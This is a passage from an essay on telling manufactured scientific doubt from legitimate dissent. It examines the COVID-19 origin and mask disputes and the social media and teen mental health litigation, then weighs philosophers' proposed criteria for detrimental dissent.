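Some scientists treated the origin of the virus as settled almost immediately. In February 2020, 27 of them published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". The phrase covered at least two ideas: that somebody engineered the virus, and that a researcher caught a natural virus while collecting samples or working in a laboratory, which requires no conspiracy.

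In WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), an expert panel found that most of the published evidence favoured an animal source, possibly bats or another species that had caught the virus from bats. The Huanan market in Wuhan played a significant part in the early spread, but the panel could not tell whether the first human infection happened there. The closest known bat viruses are too distantly related to be the direct source, and nobody has found the animal that passed the virus on. The panel found no scientific evidence that favoured deliberate manipulation over natural evolution.

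They could neither rule out nor prove a laboratory accident, because China had not supplied the records they needed. WHO had asked China for hundreds of early genetic sequences, details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets, and information about safety in its laboratories (WHO, 2025).

American intelligence agencies disagree about the origin of COVID-19. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* describes a January 2025 memo in which the CIA joined the FBI and the Department of Energy in favouring a research-related incident. Four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council still favoured a natural origin, and all considered both explanations plausible. The CIA had "low confidence" in its judgement, and Fortune (2025) reported that the judgement was not based on new intelligence.

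In *The Lab-Leak Memos*, a newsletter article sympathetic to the laboratory theory, Hart points out that every agency that has publicly changed its position has moved towards that theory. He concludes that the people who asked about it early were being reasonable. They were, but this doesn't make the theory more likely than the panel thought. The agencies' opinions also aren't independent. Hart notes that the Department of Energy relies on other agencies to collect its information.

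By 2025 the direction of the accusation had begun to reverse. The White House's *Lab Leak* (2025) presented the laboratory explanation as true, though Al Jazeera found that the page relied on a 2024 congressional report and offered no new study. In June 2026 Tulsi Gabbard, the departing director of national intelligence, released documents about the pandemic's origin. In ODNI's *Fauci Funded Wuhan Lab Research That Sparked COVID*, she accused Anthony Fauci, the government's former leading infectious disease official, of helping to suppress the truth about a leak. DiResta (2026) rejected that reading of the documents in *Tulsi Gabbard’s Fauci Files Don’t Prove What She Says They Prove*. Çebi Demir (2026) reported in *US intelligence chief releases declassified COVID-19 records, alleges Fauci misled Congress* that Fauci denies misleading anybody and considers both origins plausible.

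Gabbard's charge, like the *Lancet* statement, was made before the evidence had settled. Fauci could have hidden the truth about a laboratory leak only if there was one, and at the end of 2026 nobody has established that there was. He might still have misled Congress about his dealings with intelligence officials, but that is a separate accusation with its own evidence.

### Whether masks work in the community

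In early March 2020, American health officials told the public not to wear masks, but on 3 April they began recommending them. Anyone who equated the official position with established science would have had to accuse supporters of masks of manufacturing doubt in March, and opponents of masks of doing so in April.

That October, Atlas tweeted "Masks work? NO!" and Twitter removed it. YouTube later took down the Florida discussion for contradicting "the consensus of local and global health authorities" about masks. Laboratory tests had shown that masks block some droplets, but when Atlas wrote, nobody had published a randomised trial of whether they protected the public from COVID-19, so a flat yes would have been as overconfident as his no. The health authorities agreed on what to advise but had not established how well it worked.

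Three large trials later gave these results:

| Trial | Outcome measured | Encouraged to wear masks | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark, 2020 (about 4,900 people) | Infection | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| Bangladesh, 2020–21 (about 342,000 people) | Symptoms, with antibodies confirming infection | 0.68% | 0.76% |
| Norway, 2023 (about 4,600 people) | Respiratory symptoms people reported themselves | 8.9% | 12.2% |

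All three results favour masks, but none is decisive. The Danish trial was big enough to detect a halving of infections but not a much smaller effect, so its result was compatible with substantial protection or with none. The Norwegian participants knew whether they were wearing masks, which may have affected what they reported.

The trials also measure the effect of encouraging people to wear masks, and many people don't comply. In Bangladesh, encouragement raised proper mask use from 13 to 42 per cent. If a mask cuts its wearer's risk by 20 per cent, but only 40 per cent of the people asked to wear one do so, risk across the whole group falls by about 8 per cent. Only a very large study can distinguish a reduction that small from chance.

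In 2023 Tom Jefferson and colleagues pooled the available trials for Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. They concluded that wearing masks in the community "probably makes little or no difference" to flu-like or COVID-like illness. Cochrane's editor-in-chief objected to summarising this as "masks don't work", because the review had examined programmes to promote masks and its results were inconclusive.

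The dispute over masks remained unresolved in 2025 and 2026. The trials still made it unlikely that asking the public to wear masks would prevent most infections, but a modest benefit was quite possible, and that can be worthwhile when a disease is common and masks are cheap. Dissenters were right that officials had overstated the evidence, but wrong if they claimed to know that masks did nothing. Further trials could settle the dispute over masks, whereas the origin of the virus may stay unknown unless China releases its records or somebody finds an animal source.

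### When the charge could be true

By the end of 2020, there was good evidence that the Pfizer vaccine protected people against COVID-19. In a trial with about 18,000 people in each group, 8 vaccinated people developed the disease, compared with 162 who received a placebo. Random assignment ruled out the kind of hidden cause that Fisher had proposed for smoking. Someone who later told the public that the vaccine offered no protection against the disease was disputing an established causal finding.

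Some people also made an organised business of spreading such claims. In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, traced 65 per cent of a large sample of anti-vaccine posts to twelve people, some of whom sold alternative remedies. Facebook disputed that the twelve had so much influence. An accuser would still need evidence of each person's purpose, because people who sell a remedy may also believe in it.

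The scientists who wrote the declaration don't fit easily into this group. Gorski and Yamey report that these scientists opposed mass vaccination at the Florida discussion. But Kulldorff wrote that same month that vaccines were important for older people at high risk, while opposing them for children and people who had recovered from the virus. His support for vaccinating older people agreed with the trial, and his objections concerned groups for whom the benefit was smaller or less certain.

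Anyone who accuses someone of manufacturing doubt therefore has to name a particular finding and show that it was well supported when the accused disputed it. A consensus that formed later doesn't show this, and neither does agreement about which policy to adopt. If no such finding existed, the charge is false no matter how much money was involved, though the accused may still have been careless or dishonest. Officials who wanted restrictions in autumn 2020 could instead have answered the declaration by arguing that lockdowns would probably save enough lives to justify the harm they would cause.

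## Social media and adolescent mental health: is the causal finding established?

On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury held Meta, which owns Instagram and Facebook, and Google's YouTube liable for harming a young woman who had used their platforms since childhood. The trial drew comparisons with the tobacco lawsuits of the 1990s, according to CBS News' *Meta and YouTube found liable on all charges*. By then scientists had agreed for some thirty years that smoking causes lung cancer, whereas researchers, many with no tie to the social media companies, still disagree about whether social media makes teenagers depressed. Anyone who makes the comparison therefore has to say which finding the social media companies denied.

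### Four claims

The best-known critic of the platforms is Jonathan Haidt, a social psychologist at New York University and the author of *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Haidt and Rausch (2026), in *Social media is harming adolescents*, distinguish the question of whether the product is safe from the question of whether it caused a historical trend. The public argument involves at least four claims:

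- Some teenagers suffer direct harm on the platforms, such as bullying or sexual extortion.
- Heavy use makes teenagers more depressed or anxious on average.
- The spread of social media in the early 2010s caused much of the rise in teenage depression and self-harm that followed.
- The companies designed their platforms to be hard to stop using.

Hardly anybody disputes the direct harms. In a survey that Arturo Béjar led at Instagram, 13 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 reported unwanted sexual advances in the previous week. The claim about design could be true even if the claim about depression were false, since an app can take up hours of a teenager's day without making her depressed.

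An average can also hide serious harm. Suppose one teenager in ten gets worse by half a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores vary) and the other nine improve by a twentieth of one. The average would barely change, but about 4 million of the roughly 39 million American users aged 10 to 19 would be worse off.

### Correlations

In a British study of 10,904 14-year-olds, girls who spent more than five hours a day on social media were 2.65 times as likely to be depressed as girls who spent less than one. In a 2022 meta-analysis, the odds of depression rose by 13 per cent with each extra daily hour, which compounds to about 84 per cent over five hours.

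These associations are much weaker than the one between smoking and lung cancer. A confounder that was 4.7 times as common among the heaviest users, and also multiplied the risk of depression by 4.7, could explain the whole British result. To explain Hammond and Horn's result for smokers, both numbers would have to be about 21. No single confounder is obviously strong enough in the British case, but several together might be. Depression could also lead teenagers to spend more time online, which is far more plausible than Fisher's suggestion that early cancer makes people smoke.

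Researchers also disagree about which correlation to look at. In a disputed 2019 study, the psychologists Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski found that digital technology explained at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in teenagers' well-being. A 2022 meta-analysis of 226 studies by Jeff Hancock and colleagues also found a correlation of only 0.01 between social media use and overall well-being.

Haidt and Rausch object that such figures blend together different technologies, people and outcomes. The objection is fair, because their claim is about depression and anxiety, especially in girls, not well-being in general. In Hancock's own data the correlation was 0.13 for depression and 0.18 for anxiety, but social media use still accounts for only about 2 per cent of the variation in depression and 3 per cent in anxiety. A researcher who tries enough subgroups may also find a large correlation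 in one of them by chance.

### Which comes first?

Cohort studies can help show whether social media use or depression comes first. The psychologist Candice Odgers, reviewing Haidt's book in *Nature*, wrote that young people who already have problems use the platforms more, or differently, and that the studies do not suggest that use predicts depression. Haidt and Rausch reply that the three studies she cited don't support her conclusion. They point to a cohort of 6,595 Americans aged 12 to 15 in which heavy use predicted later symptoms, and another in which increases in use came before increases in depression.

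Results from other cohorts differ. Ingram, in *Social media and teen mental health*, describes a University of Manchester study in which time on social media did not predict later symptoms in girls or boys. In another study he describes, boys in late adolescence who used no social media were at greater risk than heavy users. Odgers's claim now looks too strong, but the cohorts don't seem to settle the matter. Even when social media use precedes symptoms, something else, such as trouble at home, may cause both.

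### Giving up social media

Researchers can test for a causal effect more directly by asking randomly chosen people to give up or cut down on social media for a while. Several teams have pooled the results of these trials.

| Analysis | Outcome | Average improvement, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Ferguson, 27 studies | Mixed | 0.09 (95% interval −0.02 to 0.20) |
| The same data, under a week | Mixed | −0.18 |
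| The same data, over a week | Mixed | 0.16 |
| 32 trials cited by Haidt and Rausch | Depression | 0.19 |
| The same 32 trials | Anxiety | 0.28 |
| *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms* | Depression | 0.28 |

Haidt and Rausch think very short breaks make people feel worse because they cause something like withdrawal. That would explain Ferguson's weak result, but *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, a recent meta-analysis, found no significant relationship between the length of a break and its effect.

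An improvement of a fifth of a standard deviation is small for one person but could matter across a population. Haidt and Rausch use a well-being scale with an average of 51 and a standard deviation of 7, on which a score below 41 suggests depression. About 7.7 per cent of people would score that low. If everyone improved by 0.22 standard deviations, the share would fall by about a third, to 5.0 per cent. With Ferguson's average effect, it would fall to 6.5 per cent. Both calculations assume that the most unwell people would improve as much as everyone else, and nobody knows whether they would.

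Another weakness of the trials is that participants know they have given up social media. Many have heard that using it is bad for them, so some may report feeling better because they expect to.

Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, gives the best reply to sceptics who cite the small effects found in randomised trials. He argues that the trials test the wrong thing, for three reasons. First, they measure the effects of quitting social media, but the historical claim is about teenagers joining it, and a habit of comparing themselves with others may persist after they quit. Second, the trials last weeks, whereas teenagers use social media for years. Third, they take one person off social media while all her friends stay on it.

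An experiment led by Leonardo Bursztyn suggests how much the last difference matters. American college students wanted $59 on average to give up TikTok for a month. When told that most other students would quit too, they were willing to pay for it to happen.

If Felton is right, small effects in these trials can't refute the claim that social media caused the rise in depression, and the trials can't prove it either. He suggests randomising whole groups, such as schools, rather than individuals.

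### Natural experiments

Some researchers have instead used the uneven spread of fast internet to look for an effect. Studies in Germany, Italy, Spain and the United States found that mental health worsened where fast internet arrived, mostly among the young and especially among girls and women. But broadband brings games, pornography and late nights as well as social media. One American study covering 2000 to 2008 also found that broadband improved well-being, perhaps by creating jobs.

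Facebook's expansion provides cleaner evidence because the site opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. This is good evidence of a causal effect, although the users were college students and Facebook had no endless video feed at the time.

Comparisons between countries are harder for Haidt and Rausch to explain. IISD's *Heavy social media use tanks youths' well-being* summarises survey data in which people under 25 in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rated their lives almost a point lower on a scale of 0 to 10 than a decade earlier. In the rest of the world the average rose. Yet Helliwell, Layard and colleagues (2026) point out in *World Happiness Report 2026* that social media is equally common elsewhere. Haidt and Rausch cite a different survey, in which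 the life satisfaction of 15-year-olds fell significantly in 40 of 47 countries and territories between 2015 and 2018. If social media is the main cause, it must do much more harm in some societies than in others, and nobody has established why.

### What the reviewers concluded

Three American bodies reviewed the research in 2023 and 2024. The National Academies found that the evidence did not support the conclusion that social media changes adolescent health at the population level. The American Psychological Association said social media is not inherently beneficial or harmful. The Surgeon General found too little evidence to call it safe and recommended limiting children's access.

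Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski (2026), in *Translating scientific evidence into effective policies for health and technology requires care*, found that the three reports shared less than 1 per cent of their sources. They conclude that the evidence is still uncertain because many studies are correlational and rely on teenagers' poor estimates of their own screen time. Przybylski is a party to the dispute, but anyone can check the count of sources.

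The National Academies and the Surgeon General contradict each other less than they seem to, because harm and safety can both be unproven. They differ mainly over who should bear the burden of proof. Haidt and Rausch ask readers to apply the standard of a civil trial, that harm is more likely than not. They also argue that wrongly restricting social media would do little harm, since children would only have to wait until about 16, whereas wrongly permitting it would be catastrophic. If they are right about these consequences, restrictions are justified even when the probability of harm is well below 50 per cent. Critics would say that needless restrictions do more harm than this, and 52 per cent of American teenagers say social media makes them feel they have people who will support them through tough times.

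Heavy social media use probably makes some teenagers more depressed. The evidence that it caused most of the rise in teenage depression since 2012 is much weaker, and scientists have not established that claim in the way they had established by 1964 that smoking causes lung cancer.

### What the companies found

Most of what the public knows about the companies' internal research comes from whistleblowers and lawsuits, so the accusers have largely chosen which passages to quote. Some of the passages are damaging anyway. In one internal Meta study, a third of teenage girls said Instagram made their body image issues worse, while 22 per cent said it improved their body image. One Meta researcher, chatting with another, called Instagram "a drug" and wrote "We're basically pushers". According to court documents, 81 per cent of the clinicians in a Meta study thought social media made their patients'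 anxiety disorders worse.

The closest parallel with tobacco is Project Mercury, an experiment that Meta ran with the research firm Nielsen in 2020. Randomly chosen users deactivated Facebook for a week and, according to Meta's own summary, felt less depressed, anxious and lonely. Meta called off further work and dismissed the results as "tainted" by the "existing media narrative" about the company. One employee reportedly warned that withholding the results would resemble the tobacco companies "doing research and knowing cigs were bad" and not disclosing it.

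Meta kept evidence of harm from the public, but the result is similar to those of the published trials, so the company did not have proof of anything outsiders had missed.

### The Los Angeles trial

The plaintiff, identified in court as K.G.M., was 20 at the time of the trial. She said that using YouTube and Instagram from an early age had become an addiction and contributed to depression, body dysmorphia and suicidal thoughts. Her lawyers attacked features such as autoplay and endless scrolling rather than anything she had watched, because American law largely shields platforms from liability for what their users post.

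Meta and YouTube argued that the plaintiff's troubles had other causes. Sonia Krishna, a psychiatrist they called as an expert, told the jury that genetics and outside stresses had probably produced the plaintiff's disorders (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Genetics, Family History Behind Plaintiff’s Mental Health Struggles, Not Social Media*). A psychiatric expert for the companies also testified that the plaintiff had used the apps to cope (Daily Journal, 2026, *Defense expert says plaintiff used social media as coping tool*), and the plaintiff's lawyers challenged the expert's qualifications and fee of $1,000 an hour. Fisher had blamed genes for lung cancer, but the argument is stronger here because genes and family trouble plainly contribute to depression.

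The therapists' evidence was mixed, though their statements can both be true. One who had treated the plaintiff for years never concluded that the platforms were the root cause (Daily Journal's *Therapist says social media not primary cause of teen's mental health issues* (2026)). Victoria Burke, her former psychotherapist, called social media a contributing factor (Interaksyon's *Social media addiction trial takes new turn with therapist’s testimony*).

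The jurors deliberated for nine days. They found that both companies had been negligent and had failed to warn users of risks they knew about. They awarded $6 million, half of it in punitive damages, and Meta was to pay 70 per cent of the total.

Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused in early June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and Meta appealed in July (Los Angeles Times, *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame*, 2026). YouTube appealed within a week. In August, Meta agreed to pay nearly every American state, up to $18 billion in total (Jones, *Snap settles with two teens during trial*, 2026). Snap settled with two more plaintiffs that autumn, and lawyers expect the next of these trials in March 2027.

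The settlements are weak evidence about the science. The Straits Times' *Why social media giants are on trial in the US* reports that 29 of the states had been seeking as much as $1.4 trillion. A company that saw even a 1.3 per cent chance of losing that much would have reason to pay $18 billion, whether or not it had done anything wrong.

### Liability and cause

The jury had to decide whether negligence by each company was a "substantial factor" in harming one woman, not whether social media harms teenagers in general. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Lawyers deliver closing arguments in landmark social media addiction trial*, report that her lawyer, Mark Lanier, explained the term with a cupcake, which contains very little baking soda but won't rise without it. Meta told reporters that the jury only had to decide whether her struggles "would have existed without Instagram", but a factor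 can also make an existing illness substantially worse.

The standard of proof was also lower than in science. Only nine of the twelve jurors had to agree, and each had only to think the claim more likely than not. A juror should therefore find for the plaintiff even when only 55 per cent sure, a level of confidence at which a scientist should keep looking for evidence. Before the trial, Kuhl had let ten of the plaintiffs' eleven proposed experts testify, but that ruling meant only that their opinions had enough scientific support for a jury to hear them.

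A general finding would not have settled K.G.M.'s case either. If heavy use multiplies the risk of depression by 1.5, about 100 of every 150 depressed heavy users would have been depressed anyway, and no medical test can identify the other 50. The jury therefore had to rely on her history and on the companies' conduct, and another jury could reasonably decide differently about another teenager.

### When a sceptic and a company say the same thing

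After the verdict, a Meta spokesperson said that teen mental health is "profoundly complex and cannot be linked to a single app". Many independent researchers would agree. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified that he did not think people could be clinically addicted to social media. A Meta safety executive told a Tennessee jury in August that she couldn't rule out addiction but had seen evidence only of "problematic use". A psychiatrist with no stake in the case might say the same, since the standard American manual of mental disorders does not list social media addiction.

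Readers can't tell who is being honest from the words alone, but a company may know things that an outside sceptic doesn't. Meta could have mentioned Project Mercury at any time, whereas Odgers could not have mentioned it in her review because the documents came out a year later. Kessler ruled against the cigarette companies partly because they had withheld this kind of information.

Meta's objection to Mercury shows how hard it can be to tell manufactured doubt from reasonable dissent. Users who had read that Facebook was bad for them may well have expected to feel better without it, and a careful sceptic would raise the same point about every published trial. But a sceptic would then want a better experiment, and Meta was unusually well placed to run one. It could have given randomly chosen users a less absorbing feed without telling them what it expected to happen. Instead, it stopped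 the research, which is harder to defend than its criticism of the study.

Internal records could reveal more about Meta's motives. They would help Meta if they showed that its researchers had worried about the media narrative before seeing the results, or had rejected a favourable study for the same reason. They would count heavily against the company if the objection first appeared in a message from its lawyers or publicists after the results came in.

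Published work by outside researchers contains evidence of their good faith. The sceptics Vuorre, Orben and Przybylski reported that social media use had become more strongly associated with emotional problems, a finding that was awkward for their side. Haidt helped to create *Social Media and Mental Health*, a public document that lists studies on both sides and criticisms of his own work. He and Rausch also admit that they are "making the case for the prosecution". The plaintiffs' lawyers need checking too, because an analysis cited by Lloyd-Hurwitz and Przybylski found that pre-trial filings against the companies referred to research selectively.

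### Do the sceptics depend on company money?

Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026), in *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, examined 295 papers on social media in leading journals. About half had an author with recent funding from, employment by or collaboration with Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, but only 20 per cent of the papers revealed such a tie. Papers on mental health had ties at about the average rate. Papers on how the platforms work had them less often, which fits industrial distraction, although scientists' own interests could also explain it.

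A tie of this kind doesn't show that a paper's conclusion is wrong, or even that it favours the company. One of the more specific accusations concerns Matti Vuorre and Przybylski's study of Facebook use and well-being in 72 countries. Sigaud and colleagues (2025), in *Why Three Studies by Vuorre and Przybylski Should Not Be Used*, object that Meta was involved in its design. Facebook chose the countries and supplied data for a single group aged 13 to 34, which mixes schoolchildren with adults and could easily hide harm to young girls.

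In *Where Science Meets Discourse*, Przybylski and Vuorre (2025) reply that they disclosed both facts, that other researchers could ask Facebook for the data, and that their studies using no company data found the same basic pattern. This is a good answer to the charge that Facebook influenced the result. But it doesn't make a study of people up to 34 informative about 13-year-old girls, and Przybylski and Vuorre say they never set out to study teenage girls in particular.

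The wider case for doubt rests on uneven trends between countries, conflicting cohort studies and the difficulty of drawing conclusions from short trials. All of these would remain without Facebook's data and every study with a company tie. Money could still have influenced the size of the reported effects. Researchers could test this by comparing effects in tied and independent papers that study the same age group and outcome.

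## Criteria for telling reasonable dissent from obstruction

Several philosophers have looked for a test that would rule out the cigarette companies' denials without also ruling out Barry Marshall's claim that bacteria cause ulcers. They want to identify normatively inappropriate dissent, which has none of the benefits to knowledge that can make even mistaken dissent valuable. De Melo-Martín argues that a useful test must be reliable, so that it doesn't exclude valuable research, and must work early enough to prevent harm. Most of the proposed tests classify the tobacco case correctly, as expected, since philosophers designed them with that case in mind.

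### Norms of criticism

The philosopher Helen Longino holds that a scientific community earns its authority by having recognised places for criticism, responding to that criticism, sharing public standards and treating its qualified members as intellectual equals. Other philosophers turned two of these norms into tests for individual dissenters, requiring them to respond to criticism of their own views and to share some standards for judging theories. Intemann and de Melo-Martín (2014), in *Are there limits to scientists' obligations to seek and engage dissenters?*, describe these as the two main proposed criteria and reject both.

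Requiring a response creates a problem, because somebody has to judge whether the response is good enough. When people who had never used poppers developed AIDS, those who denied the role of HIV responded by blaming other drugs as well. Their critics could call this an evasion only because they had judged it a poor answer.

Miller adds that a community can't tell from the norm when it may stop replying. Kirstin Borgerson, defending Longino, answers that companies would have less reason to manufacture doubt if everyone distinguished the certainty needed for knowledge from the certainty needed for action. That would help, but scientists would still have to decide when to treat the question as settled.

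Requiring dissenters to share a field's standards of evidence can penalise people who are improving those standards. In the 1940s many doctors did not accept statistical correlation as a legitimate way to explain a disease, so Doll and Hill's statistical work linking smoking to lung cancer would have failed this requirement.

### Bad faith and conflicts of interest

Oreskes's 2019 book *Why Trust Science?* offers a test closer to the everyday accusation. As Miller summarises it, dissent is inappropriate when the dissenters both act in bad faith and have a conflict of interest, because they or their sponsors would lose money if people accepted the consensus.

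A financial stake is too broad a test of obstruction on its own, because people who defend established findings can have one too. De Melo-Martín and Intemann argue in *The Fight Against Doubt* (2018) that the commonly proposed tests are all flawed, and Furman's review of the book repeats two of their examples. Paul Offit, a leading defender of vaccine safety, has investments in the vaccine industry, and Rajendra Pachauri, who chaired the IPCC, had investments in alternative energy. Oreskes accepts that industry-funded research can be valuable if scientists disclose their conflicts and other scientists examine the work critically. Miller replies that her test then amounts to Longino's and has the same problems.

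The remaining criterion is bad faith. De Melo-Martín mainly argues that a person's motives are distinct from what the person does and from what follows. Someone may pay for a study to confuse the public and still get a sound one. Her example is the sugar industry's research on fat and heart disease, which she thinks was arguably sound even though it also held back research on the harms of sugar. If bad motives lead a scientist to fabricate data, the fabrication, not the motives, makes the research worthless. It is also unclear whose motives count, since one project may involve dozens of researchers, a sponsor and a publicist who all want different things.

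Biddle and Leuschner similarly conclude that motive is a poor test of whether dissent impedes knowledge. They were trying to explain what was wrong with an offer from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, which by their account promised $10,000 to scientists whose results contradicted the IPCC's fourth report. They argue that the fault can't be wanting a particular result, because scientists normally expect their experiments to come out a certain way and check their equipment when they don't. It can't be wanting money or fame either, because such motives often spread researchers across more lines of inquiry than a pure love of truth would. Biddle and Leuschner think dissent probably does impede knowledge when the dissenters care only about politics or money, but outsiders can rarely show that they have no other motive, and judging dissent this way would miss sincere people who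 do the same damage.

Some philosophers have suggested looking for outward signs of bad faith, such as appealing to the public instead of to scientists, or attacking a theory without offering an alternative. De Melo-Martín answers that when scientists ignore a group's knowledge, the group may have only the public to appeal to. She adds that a critic can find a real flaw in a study without knowing the right answer.

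De Melo-Martín's argument shows that motives can't establish whether a study is sound. They can still help a reader who can't check the study, as the bisphenol A figures do, and she accepts that suspected bad faith could justify a closer look.

### Who bears the risk of a mistake

Biddle and Leuschner's own test avoids motives. Dissent from a hypothesis is detrimental to knowledge, they propose, if all four of these conditions hold:

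1. Wrongly rejecting the hypothesis is likely to have severe consequences outside science.
2. The dissenting research violates established conventional standards.
3. The research keeps producer risks low by letting public risks rise.
4. One group bears most of the producer risks and another bears most of the public risks.

A producer risk is the risk of wrongly accepting a hypothesis such as "this chemical is harmful", which would mainly hurt the manufacturer. A public risk is the risk of wrongly rejecting it, which would leave people exposed. Some of the industry studies of bisphenol A used a strain of rat that was unusually insensitive to oestrogen, although researchers suspected the chemical of doing harm because it resembles oestrogen. This choice reduced the producer risk and increased the public risk. It also broke an explicit standard, because experts convened by the US National Toxicology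 Program had said that researchers should choose animals that respond to the kind of substance under test.

Biddle and Leuschner argue that whether dissent harms knowledge depends partly on who would suffer from a mistake. Physicists would ignore a bad paper attacking Einstein's claim that simultaneity is relative, and it would waste almost nobody's time. But when a powerful industry would lose from accepting a hypothesis, think tanks and newspapers spread even poor objections to it, and scientists have to keep answering them. The harm therefore depends on how a society organises and publicises research as well as on the research itself.

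The main objection to the four conditions is that they miss some of the clearest cases. Denying that HIV causes AIDS, or that childhood vaccines are safe, goes against the interests of the companies that make the drugs and vaccines. This doesn't refute Biddle and Leuschner, who claimed only that dissent meeting all four conditions is harmful, not that all harmful dissent meets them. But the conditions would have been little use to South Africa, because they miss Duesberg's denial that HIV causes AIDS.

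Paetkau (2024), in *Inductive risk and epistemically detrimental dissent in policy-relevant science*, tries to repair the account by treating each condition as a matter of degree and judging the four together, instead of requiring dissent to meet every one. Duesberg's dissent could then count as harmful because it scores very high on severity and standards, despite scoring low on producer risk. The revised test can classify more cases as harmful, but it is less definite because two people can agree on all four scores and still weigh them differently.

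The condition about standards is hard to apply because opponents often disagree about who broke them. Biddle and Leuschner say that McIntyre and McKitrick violated a basic standard in the hockey stick dispute by discarding a real pattern in the data as noise. Yet the National Research Council's panel agreed with the two critics that researchers should avoid one step in the original method. The critics' work contained a sound point about method and, if Biddle and Leuschner are right, a serious mistake. A test applied only to the dissent as a whole can't separate the two.

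### Skewed research and publicity

In *On epistemically detrimental dissent* (2017), Soazig Le Bihan and Iheanyi Amadi seek a simpler test. They argue that outside agendas and severe consequences are neither necessary nor sufficient for dissent to harm knowledge. They call these "contingent enabling factors", which may contribute to the harm in some settings but not in others. They identify skewed science and its effective dissemination to the public as the factors that produce the harm across many settings.

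Amadi (2017), in *Epistemically Detrimental Dissent in Climate Science*, calls research skewed when it fails the accepted standards of scientific inquiry, or when it both relies on assumptions that the scientific community has considered and rejected and defies that community's authority in order to promote some other interest. Amadi considers dissemination harmful when the researcher bypasses peer review and takes the skewed work straight to the public. This doesn't require proof that the researcher skewed the work on purpose. Darwin and Lavoisier both campaigned skilfully for their theories, but Amadi doesn't count them as offenders, because their science was sound and they campaigned mainly among other scientists.

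Duesberg fails this test, because his theory failed against the evidence and reached a president. Marshall is a harder case than Darwin. Specialists had considered the bacterial theory of ulcers and largely abandoned it by 1954, so a strict reader of Amadi's definition might have called its revival skewed. Amadi would answer that scientists can reopen a rejected idea when new evidence appears, and Marshall and Warren had cultured the bacteria. That seems right, but judging whether new evidence is good enough to reopen a question takes expertise, which the people who need a test usually lack.

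The test also misses industrial distraction. If every exercise study that Coca-Cola promoted had been accurate, none would have been skewed.

### Miller's three conditions

Miller keeps the idea that unfair risks matter but drops the assumption that industry always sides with dissenters. He proposes three conditions and holds that dissent is normatively inappropriate if it violates any of them.

- **Political legitimacy:** a politically legitimate process must have produced the dissenting view and, if a government has acted on it, led to its adoption. This could rule out massive lobbying, for instance, or require adequate representation of the people affected.
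- **Fairness:** the risks of error that follow from accepting the dissent, and the harms and benefits they bring, must fall fairly on different groups in society.
- **Workable evidential thresholds:** the amount of evidence the dissenters demand must allow researchers to make meaningful claims, and must not knowingly make some result almost impossible to reach.

Miller illustrates the last condition with statistical significance. The usual limit of 5 per cent is a convention, and 4.6 or 6 per cent would work about as well, but a limit of 45 per cent would let scientists report results barely distinguishable from chance. He also describes an industry researcher who tested genetically modified corn in 2001. After eight days, almost all the ladybirds that had eaten it were dead. In a later experiment the researcher stopped recording after seven days and judged the corn safe for ladybirds.

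This condition is the most useful of the three because anybody can apply it to a published argument. A critic who accepts only a randomised trial of smoking, which nobody can run, has ruled out any evidence that could count against cigarettes. Fisher came close to this, but he also asked for studies that scientists could do, such as comparing the genes of smokers and non-smokers.

The condition applies to the majority too. *Inconvenient truth and inductive risk in Covid-19 science* suggests that health experts who played down masks to save them for hospital staff, and scientists who dismissed the possibility of a laboratory leak for fear of encouraging xenophobia, probably changed their standards of evidence for claims they found inconvenient.

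One objection to judging dissent by its political legitimacy and fairness is that an unfair view may be true. Miller answers that scientists make value judgements throughout their research, so flawed values lead to flawed claims. He also considers a case where a true theory would be dangerous to accept, because an evil genius threatens to destroy half the world if people accept that germs cause disease. He replies that the genius, not the theory, creates the risk.

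His answer is convincing when the values influenced the work, as they did in the choice of rat, but less so when the unfairness comes only from how people use a finding. Judge Young's ruling of January 2026 means that the Energy Department's climate report probably fails the condition of political legitimacy, but that does not make what the report says about tornadoes less accurate. Miller's two political conditions are better reasons for a government not to rely on a view than for a scientist to reject it. He also leaves it to ethicists and ordinary politics to decide what is fair, and the original dispute often started there.

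### When does agreement indicate knowledge?

Sometimes the two sides disagree about the risks. Doctors thought that withholding AIDS drugs would expose patients to an unfair risk, while people who denied HIV's role in AIDS thought that giving the drugs would. Miller advises estimating the risks using whichever view is more likely to rest on knowledge, and he uses inference to the best explanation to decide which view that is.

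Scientists may agree without knowing that they are right. They may be pursuing something other than truth, such as a united front, or they may have reached a correct conclusion by luck. Somebody may have misled them, or some bias may have affected them all. If none of these explains the agreement well, the best remaining explanation is that they know. Miller's three signs of such knowledge are shared terms and basic assumptions, evidence from varied methods, and agreement among people of different backgrounds, employers and politics.

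The 1964 agreement that smoking causes lung cancer easily passes this test. It rested on interviews with patients, studies that followed healthy people, and the death rates of men who had quit, and charities and governments in two countries had endorsed it. The agreement that HIV causes AIDS also passes.

The ulcer case is more difficult for Miller. In the early 1980s stomach specialists in many countries agreed that acid caused ulcers, and trials of acid-reducing drugs supported this view. An official looking for the three signs would probably have concluded that the specialists knew the cause. Miller could reply that they held two beliefs. They were right that acid contributes, but their belief that bacteria play no part rested on much weaker evidence, including a survey that used a stain that could not show the bacteria. The signs are more reliable when an observer checks each claim separately,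 but outsiders may not realise that there are two claims until somebody overturns one.

The *Lancet* statement of February 2020 on the origin of COVID-19 fails the test, because researchers had not gathered enough varied evidence in only a few weeks. This doesn't mean that people who suspected a laboratory origin knew better. Miller similarly argues that neither Copernicus nor the Church-backed majority had knowledge. Copernicus was right that the Earth goes round the sun, but he could not explain why it seems to stand still or why the stars do not appear to shift as it moves.

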